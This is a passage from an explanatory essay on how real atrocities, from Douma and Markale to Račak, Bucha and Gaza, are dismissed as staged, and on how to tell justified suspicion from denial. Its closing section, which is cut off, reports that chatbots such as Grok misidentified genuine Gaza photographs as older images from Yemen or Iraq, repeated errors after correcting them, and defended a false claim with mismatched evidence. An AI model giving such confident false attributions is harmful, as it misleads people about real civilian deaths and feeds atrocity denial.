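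Both governments also argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless because Syrian forces were already winning. That raises a fair question about motive, but talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group that held Douma, had broken down on 6 April, and the group negotiated its surrender on the morning after the attack. People with inside knowledge of the talks told the OPCW's investigators that the pressure on civilians after the gas attack played a key role in the group's decision to surrender.

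### Turning one accusation into several hypotheses

The second OPCW team began with four scenarios. In the first, somebody brought chemical weapons to the site and used them there. In the second, an aircraft dropped them. The third covered any other way of launching or spreading them. In the fourth, there was no chemical attack, and somebody added chemicals to the scene of a conventional strike to blame one side.

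The investigators then split the accusation of staging into parts they could check. They asked whether people had acted out symptoms for the cameras, moved corpses into the building, placed the cylinders by hand over existing holes, dropped them from a neighbouring roof, or poured bleach or pesticide around the rooms. The general claim that the attack was staged is almost impossible to test, because a clever enough conspirator could have arranged any scene. But if someone poured bleach on the floor, a laboratory should find the chemicals that bleach produces in places where a person could have poured it.

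The OPCW lists more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples among the evidence its team examined. The team also consulted ten outside specialists, including a toxicologist and two ballistics experts who had never worked on the case. Syria did not let the team visit the sites. It had promised to store the cylinders securely, but in 2021 it announced that an airstrike had destroyed them. The team therefore relied heavily on what the fact-finding mission had collected, measured and photographed in 2018. The team's head, Oñate (2023), said in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that the team had not counted Syria's refusal to co-operate as evidence against it.

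### Bleach, pesticide or gas

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, but it leaves chlorinated compounds behind. Some of the most useful evidence in Douma came from phenols, which can take on chlorine atoms one at a time. Household bleach can add up to three, but the molecule is then so unreactive that adding a fourth requires chlorine gas, and no scientific study has documented bleach doing it. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound, tetrachlorophenol, in concrete from the room beneath the rooftop cylinder. They also found it on a pillow cover and in wall paint in a second building, where the other cylinder lay on a bed.

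Another possible source of the tetrachlorophenol was pesticide used to protect outdoor timber. Some of these pesticides contain it as an impurity, at 5 to 10% of the product. But their main ingredient is a phenol with five chlorine atoms, and the samples with tetrachlorophenol contained none of it. The investigators' chemist knew of no process in a residential building that would remove the main ingredient and leave the impurity.

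The wood is even harder to explain as forgery. Conifer wood from the basement of the first building and from the bed in the second contained two chlorinated compounds, trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride. Chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces both. A forger could have produced both by applying hydrochloric acid and bleach separately and rinsing the wood thoroughly in between, but scientists had not yet published the link between this pair and chlorine gas, so nobody knew to look for it.

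Chlorine gas is about 2.5 times heavier than air, so it should affect things near the floor more than things near the ceiling. A laboratory tested this by exposing pieces of the sampled wood to concentrated chlorine again. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in wood from floor level, which had already reacted heavily in Douma, and about a hundredfold in wood from about two metres up, which had had little earlier exposure. The concrete showed a similar pattern, with the most heavily chlorinated compounds in and around the hole under the cylinder, weaker traces in the street and nothing reportable 20 metres away. To imitate this with bleach, someone would have needed to use different strengths in different places and guess well where inspectors would take their samples.

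Russian military police guarded the sites when the inspectors arrived, so the rebels had no further chance to tamper with the evidence. The inspectors collected all but five of the mission's 86 environmental samples themselves, with Syrian officials watching, as al-bab (2018) reports. The concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder is weaker evidence because a third party collected it on 8 April. But the finding of chlorine gas does not depend on it, because the inspectors collected the pillow cover, the paint and the wood themselves.

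The chemistry therefore rules out the versions in which nobody released a toxic gas or somebody imitated one with bleach or pesticide, but it can't rule out rebels opening a real chlorine cylinder on their own people. Bellingcat says that no major actor proposes this, perhaps because doing so would concede that a chemical attack took place. The investigators still considered this scenario, and testing it required evidence about how the cylinders got to where they were found.

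### Placed, thrown, fired or dropped

The first cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the floor. The steel bars in the concrete were bent down towards the room below, and the walls lacked the fragment marks that an explosion would have left. The cylinder's paint had a grid pattern that matched a metal mesh on the roof, as if it had struck the mesh at speed. Its nose was white in a video from the night of the attack but yellow by the next day. The investigators interpreted the white as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly.

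The second cylinder hit the roof nearly flat, and the investigators' simulations showed that it would have needed a speed of at least 50 metres per second to break through. Ignoring air resistance, an object must fall *v*²/2*g* to reach a speed *v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 metres per second, that is about 128 metres. The investigators' simulations that included air resistance gave a minimum height of about 140 metres.

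The tallest building next door rose only 14 to 16 metres above that roof. A cylinder falling 16 metres reaches about 18 metres per second, far too slow to break through the roof, and a replica cylinder dropped from that height in tests failed to break through a replica roof. The first building had no taller building next to it. These findings rule out the version of the claim in which someone pushed the cylinders off a nearby roof.

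The rebels had large improvised mortars, known as "hell cannons", but a mortar shell has to fit closely in the barrel, and the fixed fins on these cylinders were wider than the cylinders themselves. There was also no sign of a rocket motor.

The remaining possibility is that people carried the cylinders up the stairs. OPCW estimates that each cylinder and its steel frame weighed almost 300 kilograms, and considers it highly implausible that people carried two of them up several flights of stairs, under heavy shelling, without anyone noticing. The estimate assumes a full cylinder, which weakens this argument a little. Bellingcat estimates that similar cylinders weigh 60 to 80 kilograms when empty, which a few people could carry. But an empty cylinder would not have frosted over, and the one on the bed was still leaking gas when the first people found it hours after the attack. That cylinder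 also had little corrosion on 9 April and a great deal by 25 April, so it is unlikely to have been reused from an earlier chlorine attack. Anyone who carried the cylinders up would also have had to find or make suitable holes and reproduce the damage from a fall of more than a hundred metres.

The evidence about responsibility came mostly from flight records. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between about 19:10 and 19:40. Observers recorded at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters over Douma in that period, and their timing matched take-offs from Dumayr, a Syrian airbase 32 kilometres away. Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and the rebels had no aircraft. Both countries flew this type of helicopter during the offensive, but the investigators found no conclusive information that anyone other than the Syrian air force flew those over Douma that evening.

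The investigators could not tell whether one helicopter had carried both cylinders or two had carried one each. At least two sources said that Suheil al-Hassan, the commander of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had requested chlorine munitions for that evening. The investigators did not rely on this claim because they could not corroborate it well enough.

### Where the victims died

If someone had moved the bodies into the building, the victims must have died elsewhere. Neither the verified images nor the accounts of witnesses and medics indicated wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel. Bodies carried out in the early hours of 8 April were already fully stiff, and the investigators estimated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. Together, these findings rule out old corpses and make it very unlikely that the bodies were those of people killed in the day's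 bombing.

Paul McKeigue, a professor at Edinburgh and a member of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, suggested that rebels had murdered captives in a gas chamber and then planted the bodies. New Lines Magazine treats the stiffness of the bodies as the answer to McKeigue, but this does not by itself rule out his theory, because the bodies might have looked much the same if the rebels had done this that same afternoon. Witness accounts are better evidence against it. McKeigue offered no evidence of the murders, and Bellingcat found no sign that any witness, even among those interviewed in government-held Damascus, had mentioned rebels detaining and killing dozens of people. The perpetrators would also have needed the victims' families to keep quiet after many people had fled Douma and the rebels had lost control of it.

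The positions of the dead also fit gas coming from above. Most of the 43 dead (seven men, 17 women, nine boys and ten girls) were on the stairs and the first and second floors. Since chlorine sinks, the usual advice in a gas attack was to climb, and witnesses said everybody in eastern Ghouta had learned this from the 2013 sarin attack. Two independent models of the gas suggested that climbing was fatal this time, because escape became almost impossible from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second after about 60.

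### The critics' case

In May 2019 the Working Group published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee. Henderson concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them. The fact-finding mission's final report had not mentioned this view, and the Working Group accused the OPCW of suppressing it.

Henderson had three main arguments. In his simulations, a cylinder falling onto the balcony should have gone right through the floor. At the second building, he could not find a way for the cylinder to pass through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. He also could not see how it would then have bounced sideways onto a bed that was not under the hole.

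The second OPCW team answered each point. The balcony simulation assumed a fall of at least 500 metres without explaining why. At most, it showed that the cylinder had fallen from a lower height, and the team's own estimate for a direct hit was about 175 metres. The cylinder and frame at the other site had measured about 167.5 centimetres before the impact, slightly longer than the 166-centimetre hole in the roof, but the impact bent the fins and tore the tail, leaving roughly 150 centimetres. To explain how the cylinder ended up on the bed, the experts described a possible bounce with a half-turn, and pointed out that any other resting place in the room would have been just as unlikely.

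That last answer shows only that the bounce was possible. The low drop heights also conflict with Russia's statement that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire. After consulting pilots and military analysts, the investigators replied that the helicopters could easily fly below 1,000 metres and that this flight took place after sunset. Syria and Russia could have settled the matter by supplying their flight data, but neither did.

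The second dissenter was Brendan Whelan, an inspector whom supporters first knew as "Alex". He was the main author of the fact-finding mission's first draft report, but he had stayed in Damascus because he lacked the safety training to enter Douma. In October 2019 he told a panel convened by the Courage Foundation, an offshoot of WikiLeaks, that the OPCW had suppressed evidence to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

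In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson bases the scientific part of this case on the argument that chlorine cannot explain both the foam and the way the victims lay in piles. Chlorine that killed slowly, by filling the lungs with fluid, would explain the foam but would have given the victims time to leave, while chlorine that killed almost at once would explain the piles but would have left no time for so much foam to form. Whelan's draft had said that the rapid frothing was not consistent with chlorine, and toxicologists whom OPCW staff met in June 2018 reportedly agreed. Robinson adds that victims would have turned back on meeting an irritant gas, and suggests that someone may have added some of the foam afterwards.

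This is the critics' best argument, and the OPCW has not answered it as fully as it could have. Its investigators estimated a chlorine concentration of at least 1,000 parts per million, well above the 400 that they say kills within minutes. Robinson is right that they give no source for the 1,000 figure and few details of their gas models. But the dilemma holds only if everyone died at the same speed. Concentrations varied between floors and from minute to minute, and the fact-finding mission noted victims with foam lying very close to others without it. Robinson finds it implausible that people ran from the basement into the house, but a survivor told journalists that women and children did so without knowing that gas was filling it from above.

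The June 2018 consultation is weaker evidence than it sounds. New Lines Magazine describes an informal one-hour meeting about whether to exhume bodies. Nobody took minutes, and Whelan wrote his account a couple of months later from memory and notes. After consulting other toxicologists, the fact-finding mission concluded that it could not link the symptoms to any specific chemical. The second team conceded that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine, and based its conclusion on the symptoms, samples, gas models and damage together.

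Robinson also says that unknown people rewrote Whelan's draft and removed its doubts, that Whelan protested, and that an American delegation lobbied the inspectors before the OPCW published a shorter interim report in July 2018. New Lines Magazine replies that holding back unfinished work was not unusual, and that most of the material appeared in the final report, some of it revised after further research. Even so, the OPCW could have avoided much suspicion by publishing and answering the dissenting opinions in 2019.

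Poor handling of a draft is evidence about the OPCW's managers and a reason to look harder at their conclusions, but it is much weaker evidence about what fell on Douma. American and French officials had said within days that the symptoms pointed to a nerve agent, and the OPCW found no trace of one, which makes it harder to argue that the organisation wrote what Western governments wanted. Al-bab's *Syria conflict* (2018) reports that a separate body, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, also said in September 2018 that a "vast body of evidence" supported the reports of a chemical attack. Russia rejected the 2023 report and said that the team's task had been to justify the Western airstrikes, according to EA WorldView (2023).

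### The hospital footage

The most widely shared video from that night showed a makeshift hospital about 200 metres from the apartment building where people had died. In it, medics treated frightened children and a man sprayed people with water. James Harkin, a journalist who investigated the attack for The Intercept, interviewed Anas Sobheha, a medical worker who said he had been there. Sobheha said a White Helmet had caused a panic by announcing that the children might have been exposed to chemicals. Harkin thought these children had probably not breathed chlorine, and left open whether the rush to treat them was simply confusion. But he concluded that there had been a chemical attack, and that chlorine had most likely killed the people in the apartment building.

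The Russian state channel Russia 24 told viewers that Harkin had found the hospital footage "was surely staged", and left out the video of the dead. The Intercept (2019) describes similar selective use of other sources. BBC producer Riam Dalati had written on Twitter that activists staged the hospital scene. Russian diplomats shared most of his posts, but not the one in which he wrote "The ATTACK DID HAPPEN." Forensic Architecture had concluded that the cylinders came from the air and that somebody might later have moved them slightly. Russia 24 used footage of the group's work without mentioning its main conclusion.

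The children at the hospital might have breathed chlorine, dust from the bombing or nothing worse than smoke, while the adults around them genuinely feared gas. The OPCW's toxicologist accepted that dust could explain some of the mild cases. Dalati's claim goes further, but he published no evidence for it. Even if he was right that activists exaggerated the hospital scene, that would not explain the 43 deaths, the chlorine compounds in the wood of two buildings or the cylinder dropped through a roof.

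The hospital footage was never a good test of whether the attack had happened, since people might panic in a hospital after a real gas attack or after a false rumour. It was useful to deniers because many people had seen it and part of its usual description was doubtful. Russia 24 had already misled its viewers about it in 2018 by broadcasting an interview with a boy from the video without revealing that its reporter had met him at a Syrian military facility in Damascus.

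### What the medics said after Assad's fall

Critics also found it odd that witnesses the fact-finding mission interviewed in an unnamed "Country X" described symptoms of a chemical attack, while those it interviewed in Damascus did not. According to a summary of the critics' complaints reposted by stevenwork, the mission's final report blurred this difference and never resolved it. Bellingcat suggested that the accounts differed because people in Damascus were speaking under a repressive government.

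Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Later that month, two doctors and a nurse who had worked at the Douma hospital told the news agency AFP that the Syrian authorities had forced them to lie. Hassan Oyoun, an intensive care specialist, said his interrogator had put a gun on the table, pointing at him. Oyoun then blamed the suffocation on dust and smoke. Mohammed al-Hanash, a surgeon, said officials had told him they knew where his family lived, so he gave vague answers and claimed to have been in the operating room, where victims of a gas attack would not have gone.

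Officials then had the medics repeat their answers on camera, and state television broadcast an edited version. When the medics met the OPCW's fact-finding mission at a Damascus hotel, the authorities made them record the interviews on their phones or with devices in their pockets. The medics then went to The Hague. Abou Rahal writes that they had hoped to speak to investigators in private and were shocked to find an open session of OPCW members.

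The three medics' incentives had changed by 2024, because accusing the old government was now safe and denying its crimes might not have been. But the OPCW had reported reliable indications of threats and coercion against medical staff and first responders almost two years earlier, while Assad was still in power. The medics' account also explains, at least for these three people, why the two groups of witnesses disagreed, and it undermines some of the testimony that Russia and Syria had offered as proof of staging. The investigators had concluded that there was a chlorine attack without relying on the medics' retraction.

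The authorities that replaced Assad have co-operated with the OPCW and shared documents with it. If these include flight logs or orders from April 2018, they may show who ordered the attack and whether one helicopter or two carried it out.

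## What do other claims of staging share, and when have such claims been true?

On 5 February 1994, a mortar shell exploded in Markale, an open-air market in besieged Sarajevo, killing at least 67 people and injuring more than 140. On Bosnian Serb television, the presenter Risto Djogo held up pictures of a plastic leg from the scene and said that the victims were dummies. Karadžić was still making that claim sixteen years later at his trial in The Hague, where he said that someone had scattered "dummies and old corpses" around the market and that only a few people had died, according to IWPR's *Karadzic's Markale Fraud Claim Disputed* (2010).

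The plastic leg belonged to Camil Begić, who died at the market. Karadžić had played Djogo's broadcast in his opening statement, and when Begić's son Almir saw it, he went to the police. SENSE's *Karadzic Not Convinced About Authenticity of Prosthetic Limb from Markale* reports that when Almir Begić testified, Karadžić, a psychiatrist, argued that such a leg would not have suited a man with that amputation. He also disputed Camil Begić's height, using an old photograph of him beside a bridge railing. Almir Begić stood up and showed the judges on his own leg where his father's had ended. He still had the artificial leg and offered to send it to them.

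Karadžić also played footage of an empty market, supposedly from just before the explosion. Almir Begić said such footage was filmed afterwards, once people had removed the bodies and washed away the blood. The presiding judge said it would be difficult to admit the film as evidence until someone established who had shot it and when.

David Harland, a former UN official in Sarajevo, told Karadžić that he was mixing up two questions, whether anyone had died and who had fired the shell. The claim that the bodies were dummies conflicts with the claim that the Bosnian army shelled its own people, since an attack that killed real people would not have needed dummies.

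### Who fired the Markale shell

Whether the Bosnian army had fired the shell was a reasonable question. In Detektor's *Karadzic Shocked over Markale* (2013), a British officer who visited the scene says the tall buildings around the market made him think the mortar had been nearby. Ten days after the shelling, UN investigators concluded that either side could have fired the shell. It had come from the north-north-east, where the Bosnian army's front line was 2,300 metres from the market and the Serb line was 2,600 metres away, so identifying who fired it depended on knowing how far it had flown.

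The more steeply a mortar shell comes down, the closer the mortar is likely to be. A 120-millimetre shell that lands at 235 metres per second has travelled about 6,460 metres if it falls at 55.6 degrees, but only about 1,170 metres if it falls at 86.2 degrees. Even a perfect measurement of the angle would leave six possible firing points, because the crew can choose from six propellant charges. The UN team thought nobody had measured the angle accurately enough, and could only narrow the distance to between 300 and 5,551 metres.

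The judges who tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić had more evidence. A Bosnian engineer put the angle at 55 to 65 degrees, and the defence's expert put it at 55.6 to 62.5. The engineer had also measured how deep the shell went into the ground, which gives a rough idea of its speed and therefore of the charge. At 65 degrees and with the weakest charge that fits the depth, the shell would have flown 3,600 metres, which puts the mortar about a kilometre behind the Serb front line. A shallower angle would put it further back.

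The appeal judges in Galić's case found that the trial judges had misdescribed the UN report, confused two measurements of depth, and wrongly concluded that the crew had aimed at the market itself rather than at something in the civilian area around it (ICTY, 2006). The appeal judges still thought it reasonable to conclude that the shell had come from behind Serb lines.

Karadžić's trial judges reached the same conclusion, with one dissenting, and the appeal judges upheld it in IRMCT's *Karadzic Appeal Judgement* (2019). By then the UN officer who had produced the steepest estimate had testified that he couldn't remember taking any measurements. The courts have settled who fired the shell, but that was a difficult technical question, and there was never comparable doubt about whether the victims were real.

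A second shelling of Markale, on 28 August 1995, led to similar arguments. SENSE reports that a defence expert suggested a planted explosive or a shell thrown from a roof. According to Peščanik, Karadžić's judges blamed Bosnian Serb forces, this time without dissent. In a separate case, appeal judges cleared the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević of ordering the attack, because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment and his deputy was giving the orders (Detektor's *29 godina zatvora za dvije godine terora nad Sarajlijama* (2009)). The acquittal concerns only his own responsibility, so it is not evidence that the Bosnian army fired.

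### Račak, where the police staged a scene

At Račak, a Kosovo Albanian village, the side accused of the killings staged a scene of its own. Serbian police and the Yugoslav army attacked the village on 15 January 1999, in an area where the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force, had fighters. The next day, international monitors filmed more than 20 dead men in a gully, apparently shot in the head at close range. The head of their mission, the American diplomat William Walker, publicly condemned the Yugoslav government. Yugoslav officers told the monitors that the police had been in a firefight with the KLA.

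On 18 January, police took an investigating judge, Danica Marinković, to the village mosque and showed her 40 bodies, some in what looked like military trousers, belts and boots. They also showed her a KLA headquarters with weapons, which the monitors had not seen, but did not show her the gully. In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Vlastimir Djordjevic* (2011), the trial judgment on a Serbian police chief, the judges compared her account with the monitors' film and testimony. They found that the police had set up a false scene for her and that at least some of the bodies she saw were not the ones in the film. They also found that at least 45 Kosovo Albanians had died, most of them over 50, and that the dead wore civilian clothes. These findings came twelve years later, although the film that exposed the police had been shot two days before they staged the scene.

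As Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević called Walker's report a fabrication, and at his trial he accused NATO and the KLA of staging the massacre as a pretext for bombing his country. Some of the suspicion was understandable. The killings helped persuade NATO to bomb Yugoslavia, and a KLA commander testified that eight to ten of his fighters had died near Račak that morning and that their comrades took the bodies with them when they withdrew.

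The court called Helena Ranta, who had led a Finnish forensic team at Račak and had once mentioned staging as a possibility to consider. Her team had dug bullets and human tissue out of the soil, and the markings on the bullets matched those on bullets found in the bodies. IWPR's *Expert Testifies Racak Not Staged* reports that she categorically denied any staging and said the victims died where they were shot. She dismissed the Serbian tests that had found gunpowder on the hands of 37 of the dead, saying the method had been obsolete since 1968. But she left it to the court to decide whether the men had died in a battle or a massacre. IWPR also reports that the Belgrade authorities had seized on her earlier refusal to use the word "massacre".

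Ranta later said that Finnish foreign ministry officials had tried to influence her report, according to Bruxelles2's *Pressure on the forensic doctor of the Racak massacre in Kosovo?* (2008). Her account is a good reason to read the report's wording carefully, but diplomatic pressure would not explain the matching bullets.

In January 2026, Kosovo's prosecutors charged 21 former soldiers and police officers over at least 42 of the deaths. Marinković responded that the army had not been involved at all. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Račak 27 Years Later* (2026) contradicts her by quoting the army's own report from the day after the attack, which says that part of a mechanised brigade was blockading the village. Serbia made denying war crimes an offence in 2016, but Davidović and Đurović point out in *Killing the Truth* that the law exempts crimes established by the ICTY and the ICJ.

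### Bucha, and bodies seen from orbit

Russian troops occupied Bucha, a town north-west of Kyiv, until about 30 March 2022. When Ukrainian forces returned, videos showed bodies lying along Yablunska Street. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Bucha Disinformation Report* (2022) gives the exact location of one body found in Bucha with its hands tied behind its back. Russia's defence ministry called the videos "a staged production". According to The Defense Post, Russia's UN envoy, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the bodies had not been there before the Russians left and that some of them were moving.

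Satellite images made Nebenzia's claim about the timing easy to test. Cyprus Mail's *Satellite images indicate that Bucha civilian atrocities were not staged* (2022) reports that the satellite company Maxar supplied images of the town from 18, 19 and 31 March, and that at least four of them appeared to show bodies on the street. The New York Times compared Maxar's images with videos from 1 and 2 April and concluded that many of the bodies had been there for at least three weeks. A separate comparison by the news agency AFP supported that analysis (The Moscow Times' *Satellite Images Show Bodies in Bucha for Weeks, Rebutting Moscow Claim* (2022)). In Centre for Information Resilience's *Disinformation & Denial*, investigators matched the positions of the bodies to an image that a second company, Planet, had taken on 21 March. Anyone who arranged those bodies would have had to do it while Russian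 soldiers controlled the street.

In satellite images, a body is only a dark shape of about the right size, so investigators had to rely on the bodies and on witnesses to learn how people had died and who had killed them. By August 2022, Bucha officials had counted 458 bodies, 419 of them with signs of violence. In December, the UN human rights office said it had documented the unlawful killing of 73 civilians in the town and was still checking another 105 cases.

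DW reports that supporters of the Russian account favored a video, filmed from a car, in which a corpse seemed to move its arm. What looked like an arm was a mark on the windscreen.

### Children mistaken for dolls

BBC's *Omer and Omar* tells the stories of two four-year-old boys whose deaths social media users denied early in the Israel-Gaza war of 2023. Omer Siman-Tov was Israeli and Omar Bilal al-Banna was Palestinian, and they had lived about 23 kilometres apart. After Omar's death, Israel's government account on X accused Hamas of passing off a doll as a dead child, and several Israeli embassies repeated the claim. Michigan Public's *Civilian deaths are being dismissed as 'crisis actors' in Gaza and Israel* (2023) reports that the BBC found Omar's family and that the account deleted its post. In AAP FactCheck's *Images show Palestinian boy, not a doll*, the journalists who had filmed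 and photographed his body confirmed that it was real.

The Jerusalem Post then published a picture of a dead baby in rigor mortis as proof that he was a doll. It withdrew the article after a backlash, blaming "faulty sourcing". A pathologist whom AAP FactCheck consulted about another such claim explained that pale skin and discoloured eyes, which people had taken as evidence that nobody had died, are common after death.

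Israelis faced the same accusation. Rotem Mathias, who was 16, saw Hamas gunmen kill his parents on 7 October. The BBC's *False claims of staged deaths surge in Israel-Gaza war* describes a viral video that used edited clips from his and his sisters' television interviews to claim that they were "crisis actors".

Métézeau, Benzaquen and Falez (2025) investigated Gazawood, an X account with more than 70,000 followers that regularly claimed to expose staged scenes from Gaza. The Israeli organisation Fake Reporter judged only 5.75% of the account's "debunks" credible, or about one in 17. Being occasionally right may have helped the account keep its followers.

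### The recurring moves

The campaigns over these cases, like those over Srebrenica and Douma, share several moves. One is to *seize on a single anomaly*, such as a plastic leg, a pale baby or an arm that seems to move. Asking about an anomaly is sensible, but real scenes are full of them. A crowded market, for example, may well include a man with an artificial leg.

Another move is to *demand proof that nobody can supply*. Karadžić complained that nobody could give him the name and autopsy results of a body in his film, though he could not establish where the film came from. According to Harland, Bosnian Serb forces had refused to let UN investigators inspect possible firing positions, while the Bosnian government had allowed it. Syria similarly refused to let the OPCW's second team visit the sites at Douma. Karadžić's lawyers were entitled to insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt in a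 criminal trial. Outside a court, though, the lack of such proof about who fired a shell is not evidence that the other side fired it.

Deniers also *offer incompatible explanations*. They have claimed that the bodies in Bucha were living actors, corpses brought in later, or people Ukrainian forces had killed. An honest investigator may also start with several hypotheses, as the OPCW did, but tests them and drops the ones that fail.

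*Attacking the witnesses* is harder to judge, because witnesses sometimes lie and courts allow lawyers to question their motives. Karadžić suggested that the Bosnian engineer was biased because he had once worked for the Bosnian army. That was a fair point to raise, but the judges could compare the engineer's figures with those of a UN officer and the defence's own expert. Milošević accused Ranta of belonging to a NATO conspiracy, but that did not explain the bullets.

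The last move is to *use one real fake to discredit everything else*. It needs a real fake, and wars supply plenty of them.

### Fabrications that people believed

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl called Nayirah told a group of US Congress members that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them on the floor to die. The event's organisers withheld her surname, saying this would protect her family. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, senators cited it in the debate on going to war, and Amnesty International reported that more than 300 premature babies had died this way.

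While Iraq occupied Kuwait, nobody could properly check Nayirah's story that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. Iraqi forces left at the end of February 1991, and within weeks hospital doctors told the ABC News reporter John Martin that it had not happened. Amnesty withdrew its claim in April. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington. A public relations firm working for a group largely funded by the Kuwaiti government had helped prepare her testimony. It took about six months to discredit the story and fifteen to find out who had told it. Other evidence showed that Iraqi soldiers did torture and kill people in Kuwait.

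Journalists disproved the false reports from Timișoara, in western Romania, more quickly. In December 1989 security forces shot at demonstrators there, and news agencies soon reported more than 4,000 deaths. Television stations around the world showed a row of scarred corpses and described them as victims of torture. About five weeks later, journalists established that these people had died of other causes before the shooting. The bodies had come from a paupers' cemetery, and the scars were from autopsies. The most famous picture showed a dead baby on a dead woman's body, but the two were not related.

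The true death toll in Timișoara was around a hundred. The authorities had secretly taken some 40 bodies from the hospital morgue and burned them in Bucharest, which is one reason people were digging in the cemetery for missing relatives. Some of the error was probably an honest mistake, made because the state was hiding its real victims.

Within days of the attack on 7 October 2023, a story spread that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies in the Israeli village of Kfar Aza. The massacre there was real, and Snopes' *40 Israeli Babies Beheaded by Hamas* (2023) lists the journalists' photographs and videos that documented it. An Israeli military spokesperson asked CNN, "Does it matter if it's burning or decapitation?" The difference matters little morally, but it matters a great deal to anyone who later has to defend the evidence. In December, Israeli social security data documented the deaths of 36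 children of all ages in the whole attack, which refutes the story of 40 beheaded babies in Kfar Aza alone.

### Telling justified suspicion from denial

Several features that make people suspicious appear in both true and false reports. The false incubator story and the real killings at Račak were both useful to people who wanted a war. Both kinds of report involved dead children, interested governments and places that outsiders could not reach. A source's record of lying is also a poor guide. Alimardani and Rigot describe how, in June 2025, many Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths from air strikes, until they saw the consequences for themselves.

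The number of independent sources is more useful. When Bush and the senators repeated Nayirah's story, they added no evidence to it. At Bucha, two satellite companies and many people on the ground had separately recorded the same bodies. Early records are especially valuable because someone who stages a scene later can't change film or satellite images that already exist. The judges used such records to catch the police at Račak, and journalists used them to refute the Russian claim about Bucha.

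Names also help in checking reported deaths. Reporters could find Omar al-Banna's family, while nobody produced the names of the 300 babies reportedly taken from Kuwaiti incubators or the 40 reportedly killed in Kfar Aza. But missing names prove little in the first days or weeks, since it took years to identify most of the dead of Srebrenica.

The people who exposed the fabrications behaved differently from most deniers. Martin asked the doctors who would have known about the babies, and MacArthur found out who the witness was. Their conclusions were also narrow and did not imply that the occupation of Kuwait had been harmless. Russian officials, by contrast, kept repeating their claim about when the bodies in Bucha had appeared even after satellite images had shown it to be wrong.

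These comparisons benefit from hindsight. In the autumn of 1990, a careful person could say only that the incubator story came mainly from an unidentified witness and had not been confirmed. On 3 April 2022, the day before the first satellite images came out, a careful person might also have waited before saying who had killed the people in Bucha.

The cases are also too selective a sample to estimate how often claims of staging are true. All are famous, and courts or journalists eventually resolved most of the questions they raised. Nobody can count the fabrications that have never been exposed, or the real massacres that people dismissed as staged and stopped investigating.

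## When have chatbots called real war images false, and why?

On 26 July 2025, Associated Press (AP) photographer Abdel Kareem Hana took pictures of Palestinians struggling to get donated food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. Newspapers around the world put one of the pictures, of a distraught young girl in the crowd, on their front pages. When X users asked the chatbot Grok about it, Grok replied that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014.

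Grok's details changed from one reply to the next. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes a reply that credited the picture to the Reuters photographer Rodi Said and dated it to 11 August 2014. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) reports another that gave the date as 10 August. On 28 July, after other users had objected, Grok gave the right photographer, date and place. The next day it again called the picture "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq". AP's archive shows that this claim was wrong, because the picture belongs to a set of 11 from the kitchen, and another AP photograph shows the same girl from a different angle.

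Around the same time, the US senator Bernie Sanders posted two pictures of an emaciated boy in Gaza. A user asked Grok what year they were from, and it answered that they showed malnourished children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. Jehad Alshrafi had actually taken them for AP on 23 July 2025 in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp, as Atkinson (2025) reports in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*. The boy was two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful. According to DW, he reportedly had a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, so a sceptic could fairly ask how much the illness had contributed to his condition. Anyone who believed Grok's answer would have had no reason to ask that, because it put the boy in another country nine years earlier.

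On 2 August, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old girl, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother said Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. The chatbot Grok misidentified the photograph as one of Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl, taken in Yemen in October 2018. It later acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen when AFP tested it. Grok had already misidentified another of al-Qattaa's photographs of a starving child as one taken in Yemen in 2016. That led some users to accuse the newspaper *Libération*, which had published the photograph, of manipulation.

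Each of these answers accepted the picture as a real photograph of a suffering child but wrongly said it came from a different war. That is still a false dismissal, and it may be more persuasive than "this looks AI-generated", because a name, date and place sound researched.

### The bombed school in Minab

Within about a day of the strike on the school in Minab, Grok had given users three different origins for the same video of crowds outside the damaged building. Chandra (2026) sets out the answers in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* Grok first said the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014. Asked for proof, it linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, the building, the debris and a silver car "all match exactly", and added, "No US-Israel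 strike on an Iranian school."

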